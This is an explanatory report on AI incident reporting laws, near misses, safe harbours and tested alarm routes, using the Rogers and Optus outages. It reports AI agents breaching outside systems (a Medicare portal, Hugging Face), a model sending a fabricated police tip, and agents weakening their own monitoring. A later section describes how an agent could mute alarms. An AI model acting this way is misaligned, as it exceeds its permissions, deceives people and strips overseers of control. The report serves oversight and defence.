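OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach. (Tom's Hardware counts 84 because it starts from 18 June, the US date.) OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach. It said the other 29 were spent "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings.

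A legal deadline would have shortened only the 29 days. The table shows how three American time limits would apply to the Medicare case, although the laws that set them don't cover a breach in Australia that injured nobody.

| Limit, counted from 12 August | Latest notice | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days, as in California now | 27 August | 69 |
| 72 hours, as in New York from 2027 | 15 August | 57 |
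| 48 hours, as a panel has proposed for California | 14 August | 56 |
| None (what happened) | 10 September | 83 |

Cutting the limit from 15 days to 48 hours would have gained 13 days. Detecting the breach within a week would have gained 47.

Other companies were slow to detect incidents too. On 18 July, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip about a crime to the Philadelphia police, and nobody at the company noticed for 72 days. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached outside systems in May. Both figures are from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of a security vendor. Hugging Face, which was monitoring its own systems, had the fastest detection in these cases. A reporting deadline therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor.

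### GovAI's case for wider reporting

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, concludes that incident reporting laws have gaps. Several jurisdictions already had such laws, but the public learned of the summer's incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators, the victims and the AI companies themselves. The conclusion is clearly true of California, where officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold. It is less clear for the EU, since OpenAI did notify the authorities there, whether or not it had to.

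Kara's first recommendation is to make near misses reportable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine reporting schemes in safety-critical industries, defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but didn't. The argument for collecting them is that they are more frequent than accidents and often caused by the same weaknesses. An authority that collects them therefore has more cases to learn from, and has them earlier, than one that waits for the first death.

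US agencies define incidents differently. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA introduced the "control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The Medicare breach would be a full control incident under this definition. The practices are voluntary, and they leave out actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking, which may matter just as much to the victim.

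The definition also excludes silent failures. The invented hospital's 40 delayed X-rays were a near miss in the ordinary sense, but they weren't a control incident because the model did nothing outside its task. A law that copied the federal wording would cover agents that break into websites but not models that fail silently.

Kara also wants the rules to cover models in training, evaluation and internal use. Both OpenAI incidents happened in internal tests, and the Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Customers can't report what an internal model does because they don't use it.

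Serious cases would then get an independent investigation. OpenAI allowed one by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, after the Hugging Face breach. Kara says this summer's voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. If the company under investigation has to agree to the scope, it can keep awkward questions out.

Investigators also need records. OpenAI could find the June breach in August only because it had kept the logs of its test runs. If it had deleted logs after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone by 19 July. The brief therefore recommends that lawmakers specify which records developers must keep and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer, so that victims know whom to contact. Finally, it recommends safe harbours for early reports and a requirement that companies plan repairs, with checks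 that they carry them out and share the lessons.

### Proposals for California

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), starts from the problem that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in the wrong requirements, but waiting for evidence leaves people exposed. California's SB 53 tries to avoid this dilemma by requiring companies to supply evidence. Because the companies know the most about their models, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and then verifies their claims.

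The weak point is the supply of evidence, because the state has little to verify or learn from if the threshold excludes nearly every incident. Singer and colleagues themselves say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and they list how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape the system for years.

In August, OpenAI became the first major AI laboratory to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once fought, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The models that hacked Hugging Face were still under evaluation, so OpenAI wants the law to cover models at that stage. Developers would have to monitor them for behaviour that could get past an outside party's security and expose its confidential information.

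The word "could" extends the definition to some near misses, and the duty to monitor addresses the 54 days, which a deadline can't. The definition is still narrow. It would probably cover the Hugging Face case and might cover the Medicare files, but it would not cover the false tip to the police, which exposed no secrets. It also would not cover the 20 incomplete visa applications that Hoefer says an Anthropic model submitted to the real State Department website when a practice form failed to load.

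In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered proposals for adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations, published on 18 November, include more incident reporting, the 48-hour limit and protection for whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). They would also let the state order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting.

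### Reports from outside the frontier laboratories

All these proposals rely mainly on large developers to report on themselves. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, writing for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, think this is too narrow. Their case has four main premises:

1. The computing power used in training is a poor guide to an agent's risk, which also depends on its autonomy, its tools and where somebody uses it.
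2. The maker of an open-weight model can't see what happens to downloaded copies.
3. Training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and no reliable method yet prevents this.
4. Nobody has agreed standards for incident reports, so reports from different companies are hard to compare.

They conclude that the whole supply chain should report, including the businesses that deploy agents. The second premise is the strongest, because a developer can't report information it doesn't have, even if the law requires it to report. The first premise fits the invented hospital's ranking model, which no frontier law covers.

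In a third OpenAI incident, between 11 May and 2 July, agents used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as their own noticeboard. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Commission confirmed in September that it had an incident report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether the company or the researchers reported the incident first.

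Incidents that involve several AI systems are harder still. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe how pricing programs at German petrol stations raised prices by reacting to one another, without any agreement between the owners. Each program may have worked as its maker intended. They also describe attackers who had a model carry out a cyberattack as a series of small requests, none of which looked harmful by itself. The EU's draft guidance is written for incidents with one system and one event, so each provider could conclude that it had nothing to report.

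Changing the guidance wouldn't be enough to cover the petrol case, because higher prices are not obviously among the harms in the AI Act's definition. But the argument gives another reason to collect near misses, because an authority that receives small reports from five companies can combine them, while each company sees only its own.

When Fernández Ashman and colleagues wrote in January, outsiders had no clear way to report. The AI Office has since opened three channels (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). Insiders can report anonymously. Companies that build on another firm's model can complain about that firm. Anybody can complain about certain AI systems, but not anonymously and not about model makers' breaches of their duties. All three channels are mainly for suspected wrongdoing, so someone who sees a strange event but suspects no violation still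 has no obvious place to report it. California's portal is more open, accepting confidential reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*).

### Too many reports or too few

The obvious objection to near-miss reporting is the number of reports it could produce. Paper Notes' *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a summary of the study of nine schemes, gives an estimate of 300 near misses for every harmful event. At that ratio, an authority that now receives 20 reports of harm a year could expect 6,000 near-miss reports a year, or 24 every working day. Reading them at 20 minutes each would take one person eight hours a day.

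That is a real but reasonable burden, and the current numbers are far smaller. The TechRadar article reports roughly 30 incidents that four laboratories disclosed between July and October, while its own tally is more than 80. Even 80 reports in four months would be fewer than one a day.

Experience with medical devices suggests that underreporting is at least as big a danger. In 1986, the US General Accounting Office estimated that hospitals reported less than 1% of their device problems to the FDA. More serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries. The 1986 estimate predates that requirement, so it is a poor guide to reporting today, but it shows how much a voluntary system can miss.

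Authorities can also receive too many reports. The FDA now receives more than two million device reports a year, and even that many can leave out the important ones. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour a mixture of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* describes a similar plan from 2025, with compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. A mixture lets lawmakers keep the compulsory part small while authorities still accept other reports.

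### Liability and safe harbours

An honest incident report includes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer notes that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. In the week of the November recommendations, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A lawyer who reviews a draft report in that situation will want to hold it until every sentence is certain, which delays the warning to the authority.

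A safe harbour protects an organisation from some legal consequences of reporting. GovAI suggests piloting one, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* combines safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

American aviation protects people who report mistakes. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing them and has no power to punish anyone. The aviation regulator, the FAA, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

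In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and at the same time promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The figures suggest that controllers had been seeing far more than they reported, but they don't show how much of the increase came from the duty to report and how much from the protection.

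An AI company has more to lose from reporting than an air traffic controller does, because a single report could support a claim for many millions of dollars. It can also afford lawyers to look for the limits of any protection. The aviation results may therefore not fully apply to AI companies, so a trial scheme makes sense.

The protection could cover the report and leave the incident open to legal action. A victim of a breach could still sue using its own logs, but couldn't use the company's first report as an admission. A time limit would also help. If OpenAI had needed to report within ten days of 12 August to qualify, it would have had a reason to write by 22 August instead of finishing its investigation first. However, some plaintiffs would lose evidence they could otherwise have used. That may be unfair to victims when harm has already happened, which is a good argument for limiting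 the safe harbour to near misses and early notices.

### Secrecy

Companies and governments sometimes have good reasons to keep an incident quiet. A public notice about the Medicare portal in August would have alerted attackers to a weakness that was still open. OpenAI's reporting framework puts cases that affect outside parties on a "slow track", according to Tom's Hardware. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

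These reasons justify delaying publication, but not delaying notice to the victim, who has to close the weakness, or to the authority, which can keep the information confidential. Notifying the victim, notifying the authority and publishing therefore need separate deadlines.

AI companies already share some information among themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities between companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It is unclear how the companies use this agreement. Even a perfect exchange among AI companies would not have reached Services Australia, which doesn't develop AI models.

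Confidentiality can also last too long. For years the FDA let some medical device makers send summaries of known problems to a database that doctors couldn't search. After journalists drew attention to the practice, the FDA ended it in 2019 and published the records. The database had received more than a million reports in three years. To guard against such delays, a summary could become public on a set date unless the authority gives a reason for an extension.

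### Small companies

OpenAI can assign a security team to an incident, but a company with five engineers loses a fifth of its engineering capacity while one of them spends three weeks on an investigation. Such a company might decide not to look too closely at odd results.

California's lawmakers avoided the problem by limiting SB 53 to frontier developers. They acknowledged in the law's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies' models may need further legislation in the future. The exemption spares small firms but also leaves out the risks that Matias and Zhang describe.

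Investigation accounts for most of the cost, so lawmakers could ask every company for a short first report and require a full analysis only for serious cases. Software can fill in much of the form, as in the invented hospital example. Matias and Zhang recommend public infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, partly because New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

### Authorities without enough readers

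Faster reporting helps little if the recipient is slow to read the report. The Medicare email went unread for nearly 36 hours because staff checked the mailbox once a day. Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, said the mailbox also receives hoaxes. The warning then took about another week to reach the Prime Minister's office. These delays were short compared with OpenAI's 83-day delay, but they would have removed most of the benefit of a 48-hour deadline.

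More reports would make delays worse unless authorities also had more staff. NASA's aviation scheme receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and specialists screen each one within a few working days for hazards that need an immediate alert. That requires steady funding and people who understand aircraft. An AI authority would need people who can read a model's logs, and it would have to compete for them with the companies it supervises. IAPS therefore lists government resources as a condition for a working scheme, alongside liability protection and enforcement.

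An authority with few staff can still sort reports by what would happen if it waited. An ongoing breach needs a phone call within the hour, while a near miss that the company has already contained can wait for a weekly review. If the authority can't manage even that, lawmakers should fund it before they widen the duty to report, because companies will soon notice that nobody replies to their reports.

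### What an authority can do with an early warning

An authority's most useful early step is often to pass the warning on. The weakness in the Medicare portal was still open on 15 September, 88 days after the agent used it and 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach. If the cyber security agency had passed on a warning by phone in August, the weakness could have been closed a month earlier.

A warning can also lead others to look for the same problem. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found the three cases it disclosed on 30 July. An authority could ask every developer to run such a search as soon as it received the first report.

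Stronger measures need more evidence. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from a model's provider and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq. California may gain the power to order a shutdown. Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* argues that a laboratory's internal warning should not trigger emergency powers without independent scrutiny. It is fair to require that scrutiny before a shutdown order, but not before a phone call, which does little damage if the warning is wrong.

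The first report has to contain whatever these early steps require:

| What the authority can do | What it needs to know |
|---|---|
| Have the activity stopped | Whether it is still going on, and a contact who answers at any hour |
| Help the victim | Which system, since when, and whether the victim knows |
| Warn others who may be exposed | The model, the software versions and the kind of system involved |
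| Keep evidence from disappearing | Which logs exist, and when the company would normally delete them |
| Decide how urgent the case is | Known harm, possible harm, and what nobody has checked yet |

This list omits the cause because an authority can do all five things without it. California's law requires less. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A company could include all four without mentioning that the weakness was still unfixed.

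On 12 August, OpenAI could have sent the Australian authorities something like this invented report:

> On 19 June, an AI agent in one of our internal tests entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service without permission and read non-public files. The agent is no longer active, but others may still be able to exploit the weakness. We don't yet know whether the agent reached patient records. We are phoning Services Australia now. We have kept all logs of the test. We will send the next update at noon on 14 August. You can contact us at any hour through [name and number].

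The real email of 10 September contained more, including the finding about patient records and an offer of supporting evidence. Most of that could have followed in an update.

The invented hospital's vendor would need to report the scanner's make and software version, even though the scanner isn't part of its own product. If the vendor reported only its model and conversion program, the authority would know to contact all 60 of the vendor's customers, but none of the other hospitals with the update.

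## How the route of an alarm is kept working and tested

An alarm can have the right contents and still reach nobody. At the invented hospital, the message might depend on a network, login system or power supply that has just failed. The hospital might send it to an address that the authority no longer checks. Or the monitoring program might crash, and staff might take the lack of alarms over the next week as a sign that all is well.

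Two telecom companies had the first two of these problems. Rogers in Canada lost the network that its own staff relied on, and Optus in Australia sent a notice to an outdated address. Neither outage involved a learned component, but both companies, like the hospital, had to warn their own staff, their partners and the authorities.

### Rogers, July 2022

Early on 8 July 2022, engineers at Rogers removed a filter from some routers during an upgrade. Routing data then flooded the network's core routers, which crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost phone and internet service, and Rogers needed about a day to restore it. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review published by Canada's telecom regulator, the CRTC, describes how the same failure cut off the people who had to repair the network.

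Engineers normally reached the routers through a management network, but that network ran over the crashed core. The operations centre had no backup line from another company, so Rogers had to send people to the equipment. Staff also relied on Rogers phones and internet connections, so they struggled to contact one another. Almost five hours passed before the company sent SIM cards from other operators to its remote sites. Staff couldn't read the routers' error logs at first and took about 14 hours to find the cause.

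Rogers was also late to warn outside organizations. According to Xona Partners, it told the companies that carry 9-1-1 emergency calls after 3 hours and 56 minutes, and the CRTC after 6 hours and 36 minutes. Pelmorex, which distributes Canada's public emergency alerts, learned about the outage from the news and contacted Rogers itself.

Rogers said it was late to notify the 9-1-1 companies because its operations centre had no connection. But its chief technology officer had contacted counterparts at two rival operators at 6:00, more than two and a half hours before the 9-1-1 companies were notified, so the lack of a connection can't be the whole reason. Xona Partners points out that the notice didn't have to come from the operations centre, and concludes that Rogers either had no proper plan for such messages or didn't follow it.

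No Canadian rule required the notice. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a rule in November 2022 that requires operators to give notice within 30 minutes of discovering an outage that could affect 9-1-1 calls. They must use both phone and email, so the warning can still get through if one channel is broken.

### Optus, September 2025

On 18 September 2025, an Optus firewall upgrade at an exchange in South Australia blocked calls to Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, while ordinary calls still went through. The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* reports that the outage potentially affected 605 emergency calls, of which 455 apparently never connected. Optus links two deaths to the outage, and coroners are still investigating. In July 2026 the regulator, ACMA, took Optus to court, alleging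 1,005 breaches of its emergency-call duties, according to Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026).

Most of the times below come from Optus's account to the Senate, as reported in Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage* (2025). The last one is from the *Opening Statement* to senators by the Department of Infrastructure, which is also responsible for communications.

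| Time (eastern Australia) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 September, 00:17 | The upgrade begins to block emergency calls |
| By about 00:50 | Optus and its contractor Nokia each open a ticket about failed calls |
| 10:13 | The first of at least five customers warns an Optus call centre |
| 13:15 | The ambulance service calls Optus |
| 13:51 | Optus declares a major incident |
| 14:34 | Optus confirms the repair and phones the regulator |
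| 14:45 | Optus emails the department at an old address |
| 19 September, about 15:30 | The department learns the full extent from the regulator |

In the Triple Zero outage at Optus, the first alerts arrived within about half an hour, but nobody acted on them for 13 hours. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post on Kerry Schott's independent review, explains that Nokia's engineers assumed their alert was a false alarm caused by the upgrade. Optus's engineers asked Nokia whether the upgrade explained theirs, and the investigation went no further.

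The Schott review attributes such mistakes to a lack of care. Surfing Complexity objects that the review never examines why the decisions made sense to the engineers at the time. The objection is fair, since the first fifteen firewalls in the same series had gone through the upgrade without trouble. Testing is a better remedy than telling engineers to be careful, because a few test calls through the upgraded exchange would have shown whether emergency calls were getting through.

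Optus later admitted that its procedure for passing on customers' warnings had also failed, according to a situation report by the Department of Infrastructure (2025).

The email that Optus sent to the department's old address has had more attention than it probably deserves. Optus sent it 11 minutes after confirming the repair, so using the right address couldn't have ended the outage any sooner. In a second email seven minutes later, Optus put the number of affected calls at ten (Optus, 2025). The right address would have given the department an extra day to question that figure. *Australia's telecom company sent outage alerts to wrong emails* (Muzaffar, 2025) reports that the department had announced its new address on 27 August and that Optus had already used it for other incidents. The department had also meant to keep checking the old mailbox for a while, yet the email stayed unread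 for more than a day. A copy reached the minister's office, but a staffer didn't pass it on, according to SBS News' *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says*. The office regularly receives notices of minor outages, and this one looked minor.

Several people who did check their data found nothing wrong. Nokia looked for failed emergency calls that afternoon and found none, because the calls had never reached the equipment that normally records them. Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls, handles about 32,000 a day. A few hundred missing calls over 14 hours did not stand out from the normal variation, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* (2025). Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the fault much as an average over ten scanners would hide one bad scanner.

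### A separate channel

After the outage, Rogers built a separate management network, bought backup lines from other companies and gave its incident teams phones or SIM cards that don't depend on Rogers. The hospital could similarly send each alarm both through an app on its Wi-Fi and as a text message over a mobile network. The device that sends the text would need its own battery and an account outside the hospital's login system.

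A second channel helps much less if it shares a part with the first, just as a monitor helps less if it shares the model's data. Suppose each channel is down 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both are down at once only 0.01% of the time. If both depend on a power supply that is down 0.5% of the time, they are down together at least 0.5% of the time, or at least 50 times as often.

The second channel costs money and gives attackers another way in. If the hospital saves it for emergencies, it can also stop working without anyone noticing, for example because a SIM card expires or staff change their numbers. Sending some routine messages over it each week would reveal most such problems.

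### Deputies, acknowledgement and tested addresses

At 12:25 am on the night after the Optus outage, a manager emailed several senior colleagues about two reported deaths. Nobody read the email until later that morning. Each role that receives urgent messages therefore needs a named deputy and a form of contact that wakes people up.

Optus also got Telstra's email address wrong that afternoon, but this time it had phoned as well, and Telstra's staff said that no email had arrived. Optus forwarded the message to the correct address at 3:26 pm, nine minutes after its first attempt, according to ChannelNews' *Optus Repeats Email Blunder in Triple Zero Outage Alert*. The similar mistake with the department's address went uncorrected for four days.

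The sender should treat a warning as undelivered until a person confirms it. An automatic delivery receipt isn't enough, because a mailbox can accept an email that nobody reads. If no confirmation arrives within a set time, the sender should try another channel.

Organisations can check addresses before they need them. The hospital could send the vendor and the authority a test message twice a year and ask for a reply from a named person. It should also time the reply, since a mailbox that staff open once a day, like the one that received OpenAI's Medicare warning, is unsuitable for emergencies. Five minutes after the department finally sent Optus the correct address on 22 September, an employee promised to add it to the company's database.

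### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. If the message doesn't arrive, the receiver raises an alarm, so a failed program's silence isn't mistaken for a sign that all is well.

Suppose the hospital's monitor sends a heartbeat every five minutes, and 1% of them get lost on the way. If the receiver raised an alarm after every missing heartbeat, it would raise about three false alarms a day. If it waits for three missing heartbeats in a row, and losses are independent, that falls to about one false alarm in ten years. However, staff then learn of a crashed monitor only after 10 to 15 minutes.

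The heartbeat should pass through as much of the system as possible. A message from the monitoring program shows that the program is running, but not that it still receives images or that its alarms reach anyone. If the hospital already sends a stored X-ray through the system every hour to test the model, it could also send a badly converted one and check that a test alarm arrives on a phone outside its network. The heartbeat's receiver needs its own power and network, or it may fail along with the monitor.

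Optus could have detected its fault within minutes if it had regularly placed test calls through every exchange. But Australian rules require carriers to keep non-genuine emergency calls to a minimum, so the test calls would need to be answered by a machine instead of an operator.

### Agents that could change their own monitoring

The hospital's ranking model can only return a score, so it can't switch off its monitor, but an AI agent that looks after the hospital's servers might be able to. If the IT department asked such an agent to reduce needless alarms, the agent could satisfy the request by muting the alarm for scanner 3 or by raising its threshold until it never sounded. This could happen even if the agent had no wish to escape supervision. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring that applied to them.

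Instructions alone are a weak defence, since the agent may misread them. It is safer to take away the ability:

- The monitor runs under an account that the agent can't use.
- The agent's actions go straight into a log that it can't edit or delete.
- Only a person with a separate login can change thresholds, mute alarms or edit the contact list.
- The monitor sends its heartbeat to a receiver that the agent can't reach.

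These restrictions limit the use of agents for tuning alarms, which is dull work they are good at. The hospital can still let the agent propose a change and have a person apply it. That works for a few proposals a week, but at 50 a day the person will probably start approving them without reading them.

### Testing the whole chain

Rogers had a business continuity team with annual training, but the outage still exposed the lack of SIM cards and backup lines. A drill in which everyone's phone works can't reveal such a problem, so the hospital should run some drills with the Wi-Fi switched off on the technician's phone, or with the first person on the list unavailable.

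An end-to-end test introduces a known fault and records when each person in the chain responds. For example, a tester at the hospital could take an old X-ray of a collapsed lung from scanner 3, give it the wrong label and send it to a test worklist. The wrong label keeps the image from reaching the ranking model, so it gets no score and lands at the bottom of the list. A monitor that checks only for suspicious scores will not raise an alarm, so the hospital needs one that detects missing scores. The tester switches off the rule that automatically moves waiting X-rays up, so that the drill measures how quickly people respond.

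The results might look like this, with invented times:

| Step | Time | Minutes since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Tester sends the mislabelled X-ray | 09:00 | – |
| Detect: monitor raises an alarm about the missing score | 09:12 | 12 |
| Acknowledge: deputy technician accepts the alarm | 09:34 | 22 |
| Act: deputy switches scanner 3 to arrival order | 09:35 | 1 |
| Radiologist opens the X-ray | 09:45 | 10 |
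| Diagnose: staff find the wrong label | 11:15 | 90 |
| Notify: vendor's engineer confirms the report | 11:25 | 10 |
| Notify: authority's duty officer confirms the report | 14:25 | 180 |

The hospital should first fix the acknowledgement step, although the notice to the authority and the diagnosis are the slowest steps. A patient with a collapsed lung can wait 30 minutes, and this one would have waited 45. A faster diagnosis wouldn't have helped, because the radiologist had already opened the X-ray by then. Even instant detection would still have left a wait of 33 minutes.

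The acknowledgement took so long because the program waited 20 minutes for a technician whose shift had ended. It then tried the deputy, who accepted within two minutes. Shortening the wait to three minutes would cut the acknowledgement time to five minutes and the total to 28. That is just inside the limit, so detection time should be shortened next. The monitor allowed ten minutes for a score that normally takes seconds. Cutting this to two minutes would reduce the total to 20.

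The hospital can also notify the vendor much sooner without diagnosing the fault any faster. Staff didn't write to the vendor until they knew the cause. If they had sent a first report when they switched the scanner to arrival order, the vendor could have confirmed it at about 09:45 instead of 11:25. The hospital wrote to the authority at an old address and phoned only when no reply came.

One successful drill is weak evidence that alarms get through reliably. If one alarm in ten gets lost, five drills in a row will all succeed 59% of the time. It takes 29 successful drills in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than one alarm in ten gets lost. Hospitals will not wake their technicians that often for practice, so automatic tests have to check most of the route every day, while occasional drills show whether people know what to do.

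A technician who knows that a drill is under way may mistake a real alarm for part of it, just as Nokia's engineers attributed a real alert to the upgrade. Test messages should therefore be clearly marked, and staff should treat any unmarked alarm as real. The hospital also has to agree on the drill with the authority beforehand, or the duty officer may start warning other hospitals.

On 20 October 2025, about a month after the Optus outage, 130 people from across Australia's emergency-call system took part in an exercise, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero service outage* (2025). The document lists a platform for real-time network data as part of the follow-up work but gives no response times, so it offers little basis for judging whether a warning would now travel faster. The government also planned to test the emergency-call system end to end every six months,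 starting in November 2025, according to a briefing the department released.

Published timings would be especially useful for learned components, because so few of their monitors have been evaluated live. Xona Partners recommends that telecom operators measure their incident response with fixed indicators. The hospital could use the times in the drill table as indicators and check at the next drill whether the three-minute wait had worked.
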